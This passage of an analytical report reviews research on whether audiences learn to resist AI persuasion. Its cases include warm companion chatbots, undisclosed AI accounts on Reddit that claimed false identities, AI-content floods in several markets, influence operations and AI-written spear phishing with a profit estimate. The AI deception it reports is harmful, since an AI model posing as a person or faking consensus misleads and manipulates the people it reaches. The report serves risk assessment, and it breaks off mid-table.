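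At the end, participants looked for unusual ways to use a household item, and the AI suggested some that were physically impossible. Despite feeling closer to their chatbots, those with personalised versions accepted no more of these than the others did. There was some sign that the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but only in an exploratory analysis.

### Companions

Companion chatbots are the most personal form of AI in daily use, and the best place to see whether novelty fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed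 to have feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship. About half of the participants talked about their personal lives, and the rest talked about British policies.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder, more formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

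Unlike engagement scores, helpfulness ratings did not fall over the month for either the warm or the cold version, and the two were rated about equally helpful. However, people who discussed personal matters found the AI less helpful over time. People may therefore still take a chatbot's advice after they stop finding it entertaining. If influence depends more on seeming helpful than on being entertaining, falling engagement scores are a poor guide to whether that influence is fading.

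Participants' attachment to the AI did not decline along with their liking for it. The sadness they reported about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly more with the warm versions, even as they felt less understood. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People who had talked to the warm versions for a month were also keener to have an AI companion in future, while a single conversation in a parallel experiment had no detectable effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

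Participants' wish for companionship persisted, much as people can keep checking a phone they no longer enjoy. But the study set the number of conversations, so it doesn't show that they would have kept talking to the AI on their own. After a month of conversation, the warm versions had brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

In a result that bears more directly on persuasion, people who had used the warm versions for a month believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used the cold ones, by 4.9 points. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which could be chance. The participants seem to have drawn a general conclusion from how the AI behaved, and repeated contact appears to have strengthened it. However, the single-conversation group answered a month after their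 conversation, whereas the others had just finished their twentieth, so forgetting might explain some of the gap between the two results.

Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which people who used a flattering chatbot over time found human interaction more tiring and less satisfying. If people start to prefer a chatbot's advice, they may also hear fewer of the objections a friend would raise.

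### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

All of these users knew they were talking to an AI, but on a public forum a sender can hide that as well. Researchers at the University of Zurich did so between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million people. Members post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

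The researchers' unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply. The first drew only on the post. The second also drew on the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on past replies that earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had a language model pick the best, and usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it.

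The generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. According to the summary, members never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments.

The community's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers' accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands'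 Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. Swissinfo reports that it was one of four proposed studies and the only one to involve AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and made non-binding recommendations that the researchers justify the approach better, give participants as much information as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

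After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it defended publication. In a reply that Retraction Watch quotes, it said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. As a result, no journal has reviewed the findings, and anyone who uses them has to rely on a short summary.

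The headline comparison holds up fairly well against two objections. The first is that the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because someone had since deleted them. Even if every reply to those posts had failed, the generic version's success rate would still have been about 8%, well above the human 3%. The second is that the human average includes many careless replies, but the generic and personalised versions also did better than at least 96% of the community's most successful members.

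A more serious problem is that the AI's comments included false claims about who was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released. The account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as working in a particular profession, in 43% of them, and appealed to personal experience in 65%. A person might also win more deltas by inventing a suitable biography for every discussion. The released comments don't show which model or method produced each one, so nobody can calculate how well the AI did without the false identities.

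Profiling people seems to have added very little. The personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%) and the generic ones 17% (12% to 23%). Those ranges are wide enough that there could be a modest benefit, but the accounts clearly didn't depend on the inferred details for their success.

The experiment also doesn't show whether members were starting to resist. The AI accounts posted their 1,532 comments in 1,515 different discussions, so few people would have argued with them repeatedly, and the summary gives only one success rate for the whole four months. Nobody complained, but some members may still have been suspicious. The study does make it plausible that undisclosed AI accounts can spend months in a forum of practised arguers without provoking open suspicion.

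### Longer use and greater persuasion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, links longer and more personal use of AI to greater persuasion, which would mean that people become easier to influence with experience. The basic income experiment seems to suggest otherwise, since its participants used the same assistant for three months and barely changed their minds.

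The two are compatible because they concern different stages of persuasion. Long use could make people respond more strongly when an assistant argues with them, while the field experiment mainly found that such arguments were rare and brief. It provides only a little evidence about how strongly people respond. People who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021, which is consistent with the expert report, but the difference could easily be chance. The open conversation was with a separate chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how far a familiar assistant could have moved people by arguing openly.

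One comparison might even suggest that experience with chatbots makes people more resistant. In a trial with members of a paid online survey panel, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. People recruited from voter lists, who had already used a chatbot for three months, moved by only 0.36 SD. However, the groups' different backgrounds could matter as much as the three months of use.

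There is better evidence that AI becomes more influential with longer use than that it does with personalisation. Akbulut et al. and Kirk et al. both observed people becoming more attached to an AI, or more receptive to it, over days or weeks, but neither team tested whether this made them easier to persuade. Giving the AI a memory or a profile of the user had little effect on most of what the two teams measured, and the personalised replies on Reddit did about as well as the generic ones.

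The field experiment is currently the better guide to what happens when a company slips political remarks into everyday conversations, and it suggests a small effect. The expert report's concern carries more weight when users ask the assistant for help with a decision, as they did when choosing a book. An assistant that is asked for voting advice doesn't have to wait for an opening or keep to two sentences.

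## What happens when a whole channel fills with AI content

People who can't tell which messages are AI-made can still distrust the channel that carries them. A traveller who suspects that many hotel reviews are fake may give all of them less weight without deciding which ones are fake. Discounting a whole channel avoids the main obstacle for individual readers, which is recognising AI text, because it requires only a rough idea of how common such text is.

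*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimates are based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of detection software.

### Valuing every message at the average

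A small model shows how this kind of discounting works. Suppose that a town's restaurants have 100 online reviews by people who ate there. Readers who follow one of these reviews enjoy their meal 80% of the time, compared with 50% for people who pick a restaurant at random. Restaurant owners then add AI-written reviews that contain no information, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart. If s is the AI-written share, then for someone who follows a review:

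chance of a good meal = 0.8(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.5 + 0.3(1 − s)

A review is useful only to the extent that it improves on a random choice, so a sensible reader gives each one 1 − s times its previous weight. In the table, a fully trusted review has a weight of 1.

| AI reviews added to 100 genuine ones | Weight of each review | Total weight of AI reviews | Total weight of genuine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
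| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 75 | 25 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |

The total influence of reviews is always 100, so flooding the channel with AI reviews shifts influence from honest diners to restaurant owners without increasing the total. Each additional batch brings the owners less than the last, but each owner still has a reason to add more because everyone who writes reviews shares the loss of trust.

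Readers may also stop reading reviews altogether. If they do so once a review has less than a third of its original weight, they will leave when the number of AI reviews passes 200, and no reviewer will have any influence after that. Honest diners may stop writing even earlier, since readers give their reviews no more weight than the fake ones, which would raise the AI share further.

The model assumes that readers know roughly how many reviews are AI-written, but they may badly misjudge this. It also assumes that a message is worth less when an AI writes it. That is true of a restaurant review, which is useful because the reviewer ate the meal, but the experiments with AI labels suggested it is less true of a policy argument. We should therefore expect readers to discount a whole channel mainly when its messages serve as evidence of something they can't see, such as an applicant's effort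 or a photographer's presence at a protest. The model also doesn't fit a chatbot that people open themselves, because they already know an AI is writing the messages.

### Cover letters

Before ChatGPT, a freelancer who tailored a proposal to a job showed that they had read the advertisement and put some effort into the reply. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined whether employers still valued tailored proposals once software could write them in seconds. They analysed 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely it fitted the job.

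The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT's release and 7.5 in the last four months of the data. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9, but employers couldn't see who had used it.

As tailored proposals became common, employers gave them much less weight. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. By 2024 it helped only as much as asking for $15 less, even though the standard deviation had grown by more than half, so each point on the scale counted for almost two thirds less. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release and continued when the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023.

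The employers were right to care less about tailoring, because among the workers they hired, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star result, as it once had. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted success, but employers couldn't see it. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer fitted the job slightly worse.

Oversupply explains part of what happened to applicants. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so each applicant's chance of winning would have fallen to about 46% of its earlier level even if employers had trusted proposals as much as ever. It fell to 45%, so the lower success rate isn't evidence of distrust.

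The smaller weight employers gave to tailoring is better evidence, because Galdin and Silbert estimated it by comparing applicants for the same job. The site's ranking system can't easily explain the change, since the system ignored what the proposals contained. But employers may just have read less carefully, since they seem to have considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12.

If employers learned to distrust proposals, few could have learned it from repeated bad hires, because the average employer posted only 1.7 jobs in the later part of the sample. They may have noticed that strangers' proposals had suddenly become very attentive, or used ChatGPT themselves. People can learn faster this way than by waiting for each source to make mistakes.

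They could also judge workers by their reputation scores, which reflect a worker's record on the site. The value they placed on a score one standard deviation higher rose from $28 to $46. Some of that increase may be due to the ranking system, which put workers with good reputations near the top of a list that had become twice as long.

The change hurt honest and capable applicants. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market had not gone that far, because employers still gave some weight to tailoring. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence that an audience can discount a whole class of messages within two years. But these employers were spending their own money and could check proposals against a record of past work,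 while someone reading political posts usually has less at stake and less to check them against.

### Music

The streaming service Deezer received about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). On peak days these were more than half of all new music, but AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of plays. *Dream machine* (2026), which discusses similar figures from April, calls this gap "the slop ceiling" and treats it as proof that audiences care whether a person made their music. (Slop is a common insult for low-grade AI content.)

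Deezer has a simpler explanation for the low number of plays. It automatically removes AI tracks from its recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists, so listeners rarely come across one unless they search for it. The company has an interest in crediting its own policy, and it sells the detection software that the policy relies on. But a track that nobody recommends will get few plays whatever listeners think of it.

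Many of the uploaders weren't trying to reach listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays.

The comparison is also between AI's share of new tracks and its share of all listening, which includes decades of older songs. Suppose music less than a year old gets 10% of plays and half of it is AI-made. Even if listeners had no preference between AI and human music, AI tracks would get only 5% of plays. A fair comparison would be with new songs by unknown human musicians that the service also declined to recommend.

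The figures also do not show whether listeners are growing more resistant. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the same range of 1 to 3% of plays in April. Uploads had grown by about a fifth by June, but the share of plays could have tripled or fallen by two thirds and still stayed within that range.

Listeners are unlikely to learn to avoid AI music by ear, because 97% of people in a survey commissioned by the streaming service Deezer couldn't tell AI songs from a real one. Deezer has tagged AI music since 2025, so some listeners may use the tag to avoid it. Deezer could test this by recommending AI tracks to a random group of listeners and showing the tag to only half of them.

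Other services also rely on removing content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about AI slop, cites a report that Spotify had removed 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year. As with email spam, much of what looks like people rejecting AI content may be software removing it.

### 3D models and stock images

CGTrader is a marketplace where game designers, architects and owners of 3D printers buy digital models of objects. Its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that in the year to May 2026, about one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-made, but AI models brought in only one dollar in 90. The company told its designers that buyers were "refusing to pay" for AI work.

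The sales figures don't support that. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that AI-made models made up 2.6% of sales on the site, which had begun accepting them only about a year earlier. Supply grew by 18.5% over that year. If supply means the number of models for sale, and a sixth of the additions were AI-made, AI-made models were 0.185 ÷ 6 ÷ 1.185 = 2.6% of the catalogue by the end of the year. On this rough estimate, an AI-made model was about as likely to sell as any other.

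However, the AI models made up 2.6% of sales but only 1.1% of revenue, so they sold for a little over 40% of the average price. Buyers seem to have paid less for them rather than avoided them. New models may sell better than old ones, so this calculation doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent, but the contrast between one in six and one in 90 greatly overstates buyers' reluctance.

Poor quality is a likely reason for the low prices. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* describes a survey of buyers in which 20% had found AI models not good enough, 7% had used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. Buyers who had bad experiences could have learned to avoid AI models. But *StAI Away* (Mensley, 2026) reports that 72% of buyers of models for 3D printing had never tried an AI model, so any of them who avoided AI models hadn't learned to do so by using them.

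Oversupply and ranking probably played a part as well. Demand grew by 5.1% over the year, less than a third as fast as supply, and average prices fell by 9.7%. CGTrader's chief executive told 404 Media that the site prioritizes models that sell well and get good ratings. A few disappointed early customers can therefore make a model hard to find, even for customers who would have liked it.

On a large stock-image site, AI content did much better. The site began accepting AI images in December 2022 if sellers labelled them, but kept them out of certain markets, which Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam used for comparison. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), which has the latest results, reports that the change increased total sales by 82% and reduced sales of non-AI images by 28%. If we take both figures literally, about 60% of the images sold were AI-made. The size of the effect is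 uncertain, since *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reported an earlier estimate that total sales grew by 39%. But by either estimate, customers bought large numbers of images that they knew were AI-made.

In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a Chinese site where people commission art. They found that after an image-generating model leaked, average prices for anime-style pictures fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%.

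The difference between these markets may come from what customers can inspect before they pay. Someone choosing a picture for a brochure can see nearly everything that matters about it. A 3D model can look fine on the website and then fail to print, so a careful buyer has to consider how AI-generated ones usually turn out. This fits the averaging model, in which people discount a class of products only when they can't judge each one. A political argument falls between the two, because readers can follow its reasoning but often can't check its facts.

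### Complaints and clicks

Many people say they are tired of AI content. In a March 2026 survey of 307 American consumers by the research firm Gartner, 49% agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse, as did 57% of younger consumers (Davison, 2026, *Consumers say GenAI has made content quality worse*). The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 6 points, and a single survey can't show a trend. Rogelberg reports that in larger surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2026. But that concern may be about jobs rather than content, and people who complain about AI posts may keep reading them.

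They seem to behave differently on LinkedIn, a social network for professionals. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used detection software to score 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 for signs of AI writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

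Length and links explained most of this small advantage. AI-assisted posts tended to be longer and contain fewer links, and both features go with higher engagement. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for these and other features, AI-assisted posts did about as well as the same person's other posts. People may also have used AI more often for posts they cared about. The results therefore don't prove that AI attracts readers, but they do count against the idea that readers were punishing AI posts. The researchers cite an estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts were AI-generated by then, so the audience had had plenty of time to tire of them.

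The researchers also followed authors over several months. Engagement per post rose 5.6% for authors who used AI more in the second half of their posting period than in the first, and fell 6.4% for those who used it less. The researchers did not report whether the advantage of AI posts was shrinking across the whole platform, which would be the clearest sign of fatigue with them.

Readers may be discounting the whole channel even if the advantage stays constant. If they can't tell AI posts from human ones, they will discount both equally, and comparing the two won't reveal it. Engagement would instead fall for every post. Wu and colleagues found that posts from June 2025 had roughly 13 to 23% more engagement than those from an average week, and posts from one week in February 2026 had about 37% less. But older posts had had longer to collect reactions, and the February week was the busiest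 in the data. To separate these explanations, LinkedIn could check whether the number of reactions posts receive in their first week falls over the years.

Readers may react differently if they know which posts are AI-made. Wu and colleagues cite a study of TikTok in which labels on AI content reduced engagement. They also mention a new LinkedIn feature for reporting AI slop, and *Defective, Amplified, Contested* cites Pinterest's announcement of tools that give users more control over AI content. The existence of these tools suggests that platforms receive complaints, but it doesn't show how many people use them. Even a few readers' reports could have a large effect if platforms use them to train ranking systems, because millions of other readers could then avoid having to learn to discount AI content themselves.

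### Distrust of genuine content

In the restaurant example, genuine reviews lose as much weight as fake ones. This spillover distrust gets worse if people overestimate how much content is fake.

In the Airbnb study by Jakesch and colleagues, people distrusted profiles they thought were AI-written only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. Because people are bad at telling the two apart, much of that suspicion will fall on hosts who wrote their own profiles.

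*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people mistake real news photographs for AI images. In the study, 2,870 British adults saw an article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matching AI image. Some versions named the source of the picture. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said it was AI-generated, about the same as for the unlabelled AI image (46%). Crediting the photographer reduced the figure for the real photograph only to 43%.

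The type of image people saw made no difference to whether they wanted the outlet's newsletter. Between 36 and 40% of each group wanted it. But people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than people who believed the picture was real. They also thought less of the outlet's accuracy and quality. This was true even when they had seen the genuine photograph.

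The belief may not have caused the loss of interest. Adena and colleagues asked about the picture only after people had decided whether to request the newsletter, and those who already disliked the outlet may have been more willing to call its photograph fake. The researchers partly addressed this by using the randomly assigned labels, which made some people more likely to think the AI image was AI-generated. This analysis suggested that the belief does lower opinions of the outlet, but it was too imprecise to show an effect on newsletter requests. The question about the picture also had no "unsure" option, so many people who mistook the real photograph for AI were probably guessing.

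### The liar's dividend

General doubt about what is real helps people deny true evidence. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. Suppose voters think 2% of compromising recordings of politicians are fake. If a real recording of a minister taking a bribe appears, they will be almost certain it is genuine. If they instead think 30% are fake, they will doubt the recording much more, and the minister can exploit that doubt without making a fake.

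In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by calling reports of real scandals misinformation. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal in text, but had no clear effect when they had seen a video of it.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake videos were much rarer. Video may since have lost some of that protection, and people who now mistake nearly half of genuine news photographs for AI images might accept a denial more readily. Somebody would have to repeat the experiments to test these guesses.

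The liar's dividend also makes scepticism an uncertain defence against manipulation. A campaign that can't persuade voters of a lie may be satisfied if they stop believing accurate reports, and flooding a channel with obvious fakes could achieve that even if nobody believes the fakes.

### Turning to trusted sources

People who lose confidence in a channel can still trust some of the sources in it. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' reputations, and news readers can rely more on an outlet they already know. This could even benefit the outlet, if trust in its competitors falls further than trust in the outlet itself.

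Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, where one of the researchers works. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short picture quiz. A random half had to say which pictures were AI-generated and got 28% of the answers right, while the others had to say where pictures were taken and got 88% right.

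The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet and platform they were asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days than those who took the other quiz. Five months later, they were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Few people cancelled in either group, so this small difference amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

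It is surprising that a quiz of about four minutes had such a lasting effect, and the reason isn't clear. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of readers and found no remaining difference in concern between the two groups. The quiz may have kept some readers from cancelling when they were considering it, after which their subscriptions continued by default. The extra visits came almost entirely from people who already read the newspaper a lot.

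Since 94% of the quiz takers were subscribers, the experiment shows that doubts about AI can strengthen an existing relationship with a newspaper, but not that people without one will look for a reliable source. They might instead turn to a commentator who shares their politics, or follow the news less.

Readers who retreat to well-known websites will find less AI text there, but they will still find some. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other important sites link to them. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. A reputable site may have checked its AI-assisted pages carefully, so readers could reasonably trust its pages more than the average page even if its share of AI text keeps rising.

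## What this implies for estimates of manipulation risk

An estimate of manipulation risk needs a threat model that states who would manipulate whom, by what means, and how much harm would result. Audience learning matters far more in some threat models than in others. For example, a company that fills a review site with fake praise needs readers to keep trusting reviews for years, while a thief needs only one person to trust one email.

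The table lists five threats and whether audiences could learn to resist each one. The word in brackets rates the evidence. "Strong" means experiments or field data on that threat, "moderate" means experiments or field data on something similar, "weak" means only indirect evidence, and "none" means the judgement rests on argument alone.

| Threat | Do people notice? | Do they resist if they notice? | Do they apply the lesson to new messages? | Can the sender get round it? |
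|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass posting by fake accounts | Rarely (moderate) | Probably (weak) | Perhaps by distrusting the whole platform (weak) | Yes, but followers are hard to replace (moderate) |
| AI-written scams and phishing | Depends on the story (strong) | Almost always (none) | Slightly (strong) | Easily (moderate) |
| Two-way political texting | Seldom without a notice (weak) | Partly after an intent warning, hardly after an AI label (strong) | Unknown (none) | With a new number and script (none) |
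| Assistant steered by its operator | Rarely (strong) | Partly (moderate) | Unlikely while most answers are good (moderate) | By steering less openly (moderate) |
| Companion chatbot | They know it is an AI, but not its aim (weak) | Little (weak) | Trust may grow instead (weak) | Little need to (none) |

No experiment is needed to show that people who recognise a scam rarely pay, so that cell has a confident answer but no evidence. The column on new messages matters most for the future, and only phishing has strong evidence there. That evidence comes from the healthcare organisation where training prevented about one click in eight.

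### Networks of fake accounts

AI companies publish reports on the covert influence operations they find among their users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine, and most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describe others.

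Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which rates how far content spreads, from 1 for content that stays on one platform to 6. It doesn't measure whether the content changes anyone's mind.

| Operation | Report | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts attacking US tariffs and technology policy | OpenAI, June 2026 | 1 | Little or no observable engagement |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic, September 2026 | 2 | 8,913 articles, mostly ignored |
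| About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | Anthropic, September 2026 | 2 | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| A supposed think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI, August 2026 | Low 3 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Posts for the Russian network Rybar | OpenAI, February 2026 | High 3 | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet |
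| Articles by an invented academic | OpenAI, February 2026 | Low 4 | Published by African news sites |
| Scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts |

Most AI propaganda never reached an audience, so the low figures don't show that audiences have learned to resist it. The operations that spread furthest used outlets people already followed, such as a radio station whose listeners had no obvious reason to suspect AI.

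In the Rybar case, an operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. One tweet got 57 views from an account with 827 followers, and another got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers. Since ChatGPT wrote all of them, readers' ability to spot AI text can't explain the difference in views. Readers might still have discounted all six tweets, but we can't tell without human-written tweets for comparison.

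AI companies' reports probably understate what influence operations can achieve, because the operations best at avoiding detection are the least likely to appear in them. The companies see only the operations that use their own models, and they often ban the operators before an audience has formed. OpenAI found that a large Chinese operation, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, ran Chinese models on its own computers.

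### Scarce attention and imitated consensus

Some researchers expected poor reach all along. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated AI's influence on elections. The large effects many had predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that political views are hard to change, that people are sceptical of political messages in general, and that every message competes for scarce attention. He also notes that participants in persuasion experiments were paid to talk to chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult.

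These barriers existed before language models and don't depend on people learning anything about AI, so the limited-effects view could be right even if audiences never adapt. For the same reason, low influence today isn't evidence that adaptation has begun.

General scepticism looks like a weaker barrier to AI influence than the difficulty of getting people's attention. In the eight-week field experiment, the slanted assistant rarely had an opportunity to persuade and barely changed opinions. But when people did talk with a persuasive chatbot, their opinions moved by around 10 points, even when they knew it was an AI. The risk of manipulation therefore depends largely on whether people will spend time with AI persuaders without being paid to.

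In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues focus less on the force of any single argument than on networks of AI accounts that coordinate to make it seem that many independent people agree. These accounts have lasting identities and memories, join real communities, and adapt to them. People often take the number of supporters as evidence that a view is reasonable, or at least safe to express, and a swarm can supply that evidence even if none of its posts is persuasive.

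Discounting gives only partial protection against fake comments posted in bulk. Suppose a woman sees 20 comments in favour of closing a local clinic. If she has come to believe that half of all comments are fake, she might count them as ten real supporters. The sender can then cancel out her discount by posting 20 more. She would be safe only if she could tell which comments were fake or ignored them all, including those from her real neighbours.

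The exposed operations offer little support for this scenario so far. The Malaysian platform warmed up its accounts to make them look real and let its operators order artificial views, including a million for the prime minister. Anthropic still found no sign that real communities took up its content. But most of these operations produced posts in bulk, and few had agents that could take part in a community for months. The undisclosed accounts on Reddit came closer to the scenario. They won arguments for four months without provoking complaints, though they worked alone and didn't imitate a crowd.

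### Scams and phishing

Estimates of how much phishing is AI-written vary widely. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* puts the share at 1 to 4% of reported threats for a long period, then 56% in December 2025 and 40% in January 2026. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* quotes 83% from the software company Kaseya, which counts any email that uses AI content. Hoxhunt and Kaseya both sell protection against phishing. The total volume is clearer. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* reports that Microsoft alone detected 8.3 billion phishing emails of all kinds in the first three months of 2026.

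The best-known figures on how well AI phishing works come from a small experiment in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' software searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile, and composed an email to match, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models in 2024. The profiles were accurate 88% of the time. Each of the 101 participants received a generic phishing email, one written by a human expert, one written by the AI, or one written by the AI with human help.

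The AI's emails got 54% of recipients (about 14 of 26) to click on a link, the same share as the human expert's, while the generic emails got 12% (about 3 of 26). With so few recipients, the AI's true rate could lie anywhere between roughly 35 and 71%. The participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers where they worked or studied, so they may have been unusually willing to click.

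SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes these two percentages to Microsoft's 2025 security report, along with the same claim that AI could make phishing 50 times more profitable. Kaseya repeats the percentages too. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) mentions a 450% increase in click rates, but a rise from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%. All of these figures probably come from the same experiment, in which case several industry reports rely on data from about 50 people.

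Learning protects people less from scams than from propaganda because a scammer needs only one success per victim. Suppose someone receives 100 scam messages a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of fooling them. Their chance of falling for at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. If experience halves the risk from each message, the yearly chance falls to 22%. But if scammers then send 200 messages, it returns to 39%.

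Scammers can exploit what a victim has learned. OpenAI banned a group that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and the FBI, offered to recover the losses, and asked for fees in advance. These victims had every reason to be wary, but they had learned to distrust one kind of stranger, and the new scammers seemed to be offering help. Another group sent young Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, then took payments for invented "missions". OpenAI believes this group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though the evidence comes mostly from the scammers' own messages. They blocked each victim once he had paid as much as he could, so any wariness he gained afterwards didn't reduce what they took from him.

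### One estimate with and without a discount

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how much money tailored phishing would make. Their method amounts to this formula:

profit per hour = (60 ÷ minutes per email) × (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email) − hourly wage

The calculation for AI-written emails is based on one minute of human time and 5 cents of costs per email, a payoff of $136, and a conversion rate (the share of clicks that lead to a payment) of 2.35%. It subtracts the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, which stands for what the scammer could earn in an ordinary job. If 53.8% of emails get a click, the profit is 60 × (136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − 0.05) − 2.25 = $98 an hour.

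They acknowledge that this leaves out any adaptation by the public. The next table adds it, as a fall in the click rate.

| Fall in click rate | Click rate | Hourly profit, global average wage | Hourly profit, US wage of $34.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | $98 | $66 |
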